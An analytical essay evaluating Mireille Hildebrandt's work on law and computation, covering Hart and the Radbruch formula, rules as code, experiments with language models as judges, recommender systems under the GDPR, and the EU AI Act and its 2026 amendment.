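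### Legal positivism and Radbruch's formula

Legal positivists hold that a rule is law because of its source, such as an act of parliament, and not because it is morally good. Hildebrandt claims that positivism reduces law to rigid legalism. H. L. A. Hart, the leading English-speaking positivist of the twentieth century, would have rejected this. He argued that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that they are clear in central cases and uncertain at the edges, where judges have to use discretion. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but perhaps not a bicycle. Hart also thought that separating law from morality makes it easier to criticise a wicked statute, because critics don't have to pretend that it isn't law.

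Hildebrandt uses the term "open texture" and cites Hart for it. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* she describes positivism more fairly, as the view that judges must follow the law where it is clear and have discretion where it is not. She still disagrees about the clear cases, because she thinks judges always interpret, even without noticing. If an ambulance drives into the park to reach an injured child, it is plainly a vehicle, but a judge has to consider the ban's purpose before deciding whether it applies. This is a good reply about interpretation, but it doesn't support the charge of legalism. A positivist can let the ambulance in, since Hart's theory is about what makes a rule law and doesn't require judges to apply rules rigidly.

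Radbruch's later work raises a different difficulty. In 1946, after the Nazi dictatorship, he proposed what lawyers now call the Radbruch formula. Under this formula, a statute normally prevails even if it is unjust and serves no good purpose, but it must give way once its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. A statute whose makers deliberately denied equality isn't law at all. Radbruch also blamed positivism for leaving German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes. According to *Die Radbruchsche Formel* (1991), a German essay, his interpretation was still accepted in much of the literature decades later.

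The formula usually ranks certainty before justice, but puts justice first in extreme cases. Hildebrandt's best reply, in *Code-Driven Law*, is that a value overruled in one case remains a goal of the law. This reply suits single decisions better than a general order of priority, and she objects to any theory that systematically resolves the tension. But Radbruch gave no measure of what is intolerable. Because a judge still has to decide whether a statute is intolerably unjust, the formula reduces the conflict between the values but does not remove it.

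### Rules as code

Some governments have experimented with writing legislation in computer code as well as in ordinary language, an approach known as "rules as code". Advocates say it exposes contradictions and ambiguities. Suppose a benefit goes to the parent a child "lives" with. A programmer would have to ask what happens if the child spends alternate weeks with each parent, and parliament could answer before any family ended up in court.

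Hildebrandt worries that legislatures will restrict themselves to what code can handle. Even if only the text has legal force, the code may influence how people draft and interpret it. In the 2023 paper she calls this an "effect on legal effect". The underlying problem, according to *Code-Driven Law*, is that code needs unambiguous terms, so whoever writes it enacts, interprets and applies a rule at the same time. If the programmer decides that "lives" means at least four nights a week, the program may reject a mother whose child has spent the month in hospital. One could add an exception for hospitals, but no one can foresee every case, and a general exception for "unreasonable" results would bring the ambiguity back.

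Advocates are right about unintended ambiguities, such as the alternate weeks, but Hildebrandt is right about words like "reasonable", which drafters choose because they cannot foresee every case. A legislature could use code to find the oversights and still keep the vague terms it wants. In 2023 Hildebrandt asked whether some legal norms are algorithmic by nature, so that automating them would benefit the people they apply to. Her claim that law is "fundamentally incomputable" is therefore more convincing for law as a whole than for every rule. Ződi and Bódig, who respond critically to Hildebrandt and others in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, also don't expect code to replace law. They see a practical problem of balancing different ways of guiding behaviour.

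### Is the argument specific to the EU?

Hardly anything in this argument is specific to EU law, because speech acts, punishability and Radbruch's values matter in any constitutional democracy. The EU is in some ways an awkward case for it. COHUBICOL holds that positive law assumes a sovereign state, which the EU is not, and the EU leaves most criminal punishment to its member states.

Hildebrandt could have said more about the EU's languages. The EU has 24 official languages, and every language version of a regulation is equally authentic. If the German and French texts diverge, a court has to compare the versions and consider what the regulation is for. EU law is therefore an especially good example of law that depends on interpretation.

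### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to give language models cases that human judges have already decided in experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They used four versions, varying whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The design came from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), in which Spamann and Kloehn had federal judges spend 55 minutes on the case. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 American law students.

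The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy and not on precedent. GPT-4o, like the students, relied on precedent and not on sympathy. According to Tech.co's press report *Study*, the model followed precedent in over 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but had little success. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), suggests that this formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts cannot show that, since further training might have changed the model's behaviour.

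GPT-4o behaved much like a legalist in Hildebrandt's account, who always puts certainty first. But the human judges' decisions weren't necessarily more just. If two defendants did the same thing and a court acquits only the more likeable one, it has treated like cases differently. The experiment also had only about eight judges for each version of the case. Posner and Saran leave open whether the model judged better or worse than the humans.

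Results on other legal tasks vary widely. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that AI models made no mistakes in deciding which state's law applied to a case, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports poor results on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. Judges on the examining committee warned that some of the text looked legitimate until read carefully. Newer models may well do better.

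Hildebrandt accepts that a model can simulate a judge, and these experiments measure how well it does so. They cannot show whether a model could institute law. Even if nobody could tell a model's judgment from a real one, it would bind no one until something like a statute, a contract or a judge's signature gave it legal effect.

Posner wants human judges to decide cases that could go either way, and his reason is similar to Hildebrandt's. He wants "a human to flip the coin" because people can then dispute the result. He also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision, although he thinks judges' published reasons can differ from their real ones too.

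In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine an emerging practice they call "simulated judgments", in which language models help write an opinion while a human judge remains in control of the decision and responsible for it. Formally, the judge still issues the judgment, and the model's output has no legal effect. But if she signs plausible drafts without checking them, the model will in practice have decided the case.

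## What she asks of European lawmakers, and what EU law requires of AI

At the end of *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law*, Hildebrandt writes that climate change may require extensive use of AI, for example to deal with water shortages or manage disasters. She does not want Europe to use less AI, but she wants it to be reliable, which for her means that it rests on a research design others can contest and on open science they can reproduce. Suppose a water authority uses a model to decide how much water to hold back before a dry summer. Another team should be able to rerun the model on the same data and get the same forecast. The team should also be able to object that the data predate a change of crops upstream, since rerunning the model would not reveal that problem.

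She contrasts such systems with AI built on "seductive marketing strategies" and on the assumptions of behaviourism and nudging. She also predicts that jurisdictions that understand the limits of what machines can infer from human behaviour will gain a competitive advantage. The essay covers this in only a few sentences, but Hildebrandt develops the criticism at length in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), where she applies EU law to recommender systems, the programs that select which products, posts or films a person sees.

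### Behaviourism and nudging

Behaviourism, a tradition in psychology associated with Ivan Pavlov, John Watson and B. F. Skinner, explains what people and animals do by observable stimuli and responses. Hildebrandt accepts that researchers have access only to what they can observe, but she objects when they assume that nothing else exists or matters. For example, researchers can measure whether someone ticks a box marked "I agree", but the tick is not the same as agreement.

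Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend to pick a particular option, without forbidding the others. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf. The American scholars Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, call this arrangement a choice architecture. Hildebrandt sees nudging as a successor to behaviourism because it treats people as irrational in predictable ways that others can exploit.

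Nudge theory's descent from behaviourism is debatable, because the theory draws on research into mental shortcuts and biases, which strict behaviourists would have refused to discuss. Nudges can also be open. An employer who enrols new staff in a pension scheme can tell them so and let them leave with one click. Her criticism is most convincing for "dark patterns", website designs that trick people. In her lecture slides *Profiling and the Autonomous Subject in Private Law*, Hildebrandt (2022) labels several kinds with one word each, including "deceit" for hidden fees and "fraud" for charges nobody authorised.

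Hildebrandt also argues in her slides that nudging does not work because human behaviour is unpredictable in the longer run, though she accepts that it has short-term manipulative effects. She cites a study in the journal PNAS in which rearranging people's choices had more effect than informing them or reinforcing their intentions, although the study found moderate publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. Her evidence better supports the claim that nudging is unreliable than the claim that it does not work.

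### What a click stands for

In an invented example, a job site recommends vacancies to Eva, a bookkeeper. Employers pay the site whenever somebody clicks on a sponsored vacancy. The site's developers want to know which jobs suit Eva, but a computer cannot measure suitability directly. They therefore use her clicks as a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for suitability.

Eva would like to retrain as a gardener, but she clicks on bookkeeping jobs because the site shows her little else. The program counts those clicks as a preference and shows her more bookkeeping jobs. Hildebrandt argues that such systems partly create the preferences they are supposed to detect. The site's owners also have a financial reason to steer Eva towards sponsored vacancies, whether or not they suit her.

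Clicks also become less informative once money depends on them. This is an example of the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the site ranks vacancies by clicks, employers will write titles that attract clicks, and clicks will be a weaker sign that anyone wants the job. Hildebrandt explains the effect by double anticipation. Eva, for example, may no longer click on things just because she is curious once she notices what follows. Past behaviour is then a poor guide to future behaviour, and greater mathematical precision doesn't help. Only people who can look at themselves from outside adjust in this way, which connects the essay's closing demands to Plessner.

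Hildebrandt overstates the point when she writes that such predictions will "forever be off the mark". A job site is useful if its list beats a random one, and its developers can retrain the program every week. She herself says that nobody could cope with the amount of information available today without recommender systems. She does not measure how fast users adapt, and she says that anyone who asks her for data has misunderstood, because data are never the same as what they represent. That is a fair reply about proxies in general, but she needs data to show that targeting fails in the long run, because that is an empirical claim.

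### Eva's job site under the GDPR

Hildebrandt borrows the term "choice architecture" and applies it to companies. Law determines their options when they design their systems, as a canteen's layout determines its customers' options. Unlike a hidden nudge, a law is explicit, and people can disobey it and contest it in court. She also points out that markets depend on law. Without contract law, the job site could not rely on employers to pay for clicks. In her view, legislators always shape the market and can change it.

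Her main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including clicks that the site can link to Eva's account. The company that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller" and has to comply.

The controller needs one of the six legal bases in the GDPR to use Eva's data. Hildebrandt considers consent and the controller's "legitimate interest" the most relevant to recommender systems. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A legitimate interest does not suffice if Eva's own interests or rights outweigh it, and she may object to the processing. Companies have also relied on a third basis, arguing that personalisation is part of their contract with the user. In July 2023, in a case about Facebook's owner Meta that was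 pending when Hildebrandt gave her lecture, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service.

Purpose limitation also requires the site to state its purposes and keep to them. "Finding vacancies that suit you" is a different purpose from "increasing our income from sponsored vacancies". Hildebrandt thinks people may freely consent to the first but would be unlikely to agree to the second unless somebody tricked or pressured them. If the site has to admit the second purpose, Eva can at least expect a bias toward sponsored vacancies.

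Data minimisation then limits the site to data that are necessary for the stated purpose, not merely useful. Eva's qualifications and the distance she is willing to travel pass this test. Knowing that she often logs in at three in the morning might help the site predict her clicks, but it isn't necessary for finding her a suitable job. The two principles work together, because a company that describes its purpose more honestly can justify collecting less data.

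### Automated decisions and two rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, subject to safeguards. Showing Eva one vacancy above another would probably not count as such a decision, but automatically rejecting her application would. When Hildebrandt wrote in 2022, the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the article, and she thought the question of what counts as a "decision" was crucial. Two rulings have since largely answered it.

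The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have to. By the same reasoning, if Eva's job site scores applicants and employers routinely reject those with low scores, the site cannot avoid Article 22 by pointing out that a human made the final rejection.

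In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

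Both rulings fit Hildebrandt's view that people must be able to contest what machines infer about them. They do less to address proxies. Eva could learn that a gap in her career lowered her score, but she would still have to argue that a career gap is weak evidence of how well someone keeps books.

### Legal protection by design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and to make protective settings the default. In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt regards this as an instance of a broader idea, which she named "legal protection by design". It means building the protections of fundamental rights and the rule of law into technical systems while keeping those systems' decisions contestable.

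She distinguishes legal protection by design from "legal by design", in which software carries out a legal norm automatically. If a landlord's smart lock shuts out a tenant the moment the rent is late, the tenant cannot argue first that he withheld it because the heating was broken. Legal protection by design would require a system that warns him, records the grounds for a lockout and gives him time to dispute it. Outsiders must also be able to test such systems, because it is hard to contest an output that nobody can check.

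Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, gives the example of cookie banners, which build the law's demand for a legal basis into a website. Banners never guarantee protection by themselves, and many use deceptive designs. Hildebrandt is more hopeful about them, because the interruption may remind people that sharing data is a choice. But her own theory gives reason to doubt this, since a click on "accept" is a proxy for consent, and companies that need the click have an incentive to get it by whatever means work.

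### Consumer law, equality law and the Charter

Companies had to comply with other rules even before the AI Act. Hildebrandt lists consumer law among the fields that help people act autonomously, whereas classical contract law assumes that they can. She refers to Directive 2019/770, which gives consumers contractual rights even when they provide personal data instead of paying for a digital service. EU law on unfair commercial practices, which she doesn't discuss there, also forbids traders from hiding that a search result is a paid advertisement.

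Hildebrandt mentions discrimination as a risk of recommender systems but does not apply the equality directives to them. These directives ban discrimination at work on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and age. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. If the job site marks people down for career gaps, it may disadvantage mothers even if nobody intended it.

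She places the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights first among the sources that bind those who process personal data. It protects privacy and personal data, prohibits discrimination and guarantees an effective remedy in court. Because the Charter is addressed to the EU and to member states applying EU law, it affects a private job site mainly through statutes such as the GDPR and courts' interpretation of them.

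### Her comments on the proposed AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It bans some practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Hildebrandt's (2021) *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021* begins, "My first impression is one of awe." She admired how the proposal connected safety with fundamental rights and built on existing product law. She also approved of the choice to regulate "AI systems" rather than "AI", which avoided "metaphysical speculation".

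The proposed AI Act defined AI systems by listing techniques, including machine learning and logic-based methods. The adopted Act instead defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This resembles Hildebrandt's term, automated inference, but the definition is narrower than she wanted. In 2022 she thought it reasonable to count even a spreadsheet that decides on social benefits as an AI system. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover such a spreadsheet.

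Her main objection was that the ban on manipulation applied only if a practice caused an individual physical or psychological harm. She argued that manipulation can damage democracy without any identifiable victim, and that individual harm is nearly impossible to prove. A campaign that used AI to persuade one voter in a hundred to stay at home might decide an election, but no single voter could show an injury. The adopted Article 5 partly addresses her objection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it covers techniques that influence groups as well as individuals, but the harm must be significant. Under Recital 29, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so the ban probably doesn't cover Eva's sponsored vacancies.

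Hildebrandt had more success with social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. She asked why the proposal banned it only for governments, and the adopted ban also covers private companies.

She also wanted the Act to treat as high-risk every system intended "to research, apply or decide positive law", so that someone would test these systems before lawyers relied on them. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that help courts research and apply the law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, but not a law firm's search tool. Such a tool can also affect a judgment if it omits a precedent that would have won counsel the case. However, her wording would also impose the full requirements on a simple program that ranks statutes for students, so a narrower extension would have been easier to defend.

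Her proposal that independent bodies check all systems on the list largely failed. Under the Act, most providers assess their own systems, and only biometric systems may need outside assessment. She also shared a worry raised by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that uniform EU rules might prevent member states from regulating AI more strictly. If so, a system missing from the list could be less regulated than before.

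The proposal gave individuals no new rights, and Hildebrandt asked for four.

| Right she proposed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not to be subject to prohibited practices | The Act bans the practices but creates no individual right. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the supervisory authority. |
| To object to decisions made by high-risk systems | The Act contains no right to object. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation. |
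| To seek a court injunction, or have an NGO do so on one's behalf | The Act does not create this right, but it leaves other remedies intact. |
| For NGOs to seek an injunction in their own name | Approved organisations can bring such actions on behalf of consumers. |

A complaint is weaker than a lawsuit, because the authority takes it into account when supervising the market but need not decide the complainant's own case. The right to an explanation is more useful than it looks, because it also applies when a human makes the decision based on a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are, in effect, fully automated. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc nevertheless describes the right as in the shadow of its GDPR equivalent and limited to high-risk systems.

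### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Eva's job site launches its recommender in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it.

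The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 85 and 86, but it temporarily weakened Article 86. That article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those the amendment postponed. A company could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under the Act before December 2027.

Other changes increase protection. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. More companies may now process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. This matters for the equality directives, because a job site can hardly find out whether it disadvantages an ethnic minority without data on ethnicity.

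The Commission also gained the power to supervise AI built into very large online platforms, starting from the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already requires of them. Hildebrandt had pointed out in her 2022 slides that the two laws did not connect their assessments.

### Does understanding the limits pay?

When Hildebrandt predicts a competitive advantage, she doesn't mention the EU or say how to measure the advantage. Her 2022 paper suggests it might arise because legal limits free developers from incentives to manipulate users, so they build systems that work better. Companies outside Europe may adopt the same standards worldwide because separate versions would cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

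Hildebrandt cites two companies that did well with less targeting. The New York Times stopped behavioural advertising in Europe when the GDPR took effect and reported higher advertising revenue. Procter & Gamble substantially cut its digital advertising budget and reported reaching 10 per cent more people a year later. Both cases count against the belief that more profiling always pays. But both are famous brands, and nobody knows how they would have done without these changes. Procter & Gamble also made its cuts before the GDPR applied, so its success cannot show that regulation helped.

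Critics think Europe's rules hold it back. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment "more cosmetic than real", because it mostly allows more time. She cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that about 70 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017 came from the United States. This finding is a serious problem for anyone who expects regulation to make Europe a leader. But it doesn't show that regulation caused the gap, because most of that period came before the AI Act and American companies had far more capital and computing power.

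EU institutions say they can have both protection and competitiveness. The European Commission still claims on its *AI Act* page that the law positions Europe to play a leading role globally, and the European Parliament, in its *AI Act* (2026) announcement, presents the simplification as a way to help companies while keeping the main provisions. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data. Legislators would have had less reason to loosen strict rules if they had been confident that those rules already gave companies an advantage.

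The delay also has a more practical cause. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Engineers and regulators have taken years to agree on how a company can prove that its AI has the reliability Hildebrandt asks for.

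The Brussels effect supports her prediction less than it seems to. If American and Chinese companies adopt European standards everywhere, people elsewhere may be better protected, but the standards no longer set European companies apart. European companies would keep an advantage only if they met the standards sooner or more cheaply than their rivals.

Hildebrandt distrusts weighing rights against compliance costs, which she compares to weighing the cost of anti-corruption laws against the benefits of corruption. Her comparison is a good reason to protect rights even when doing so loses money. But whether protecting them is also profitable is an economic question, and there is hardly any evidence yet for high-risk AI because no company has had to follow the AI Act's main requirements for it. After December 2027, researchers could compare hiring software built to those requirements with software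 sold only outside the EU to see which makes fewer mistakes and which sells better.
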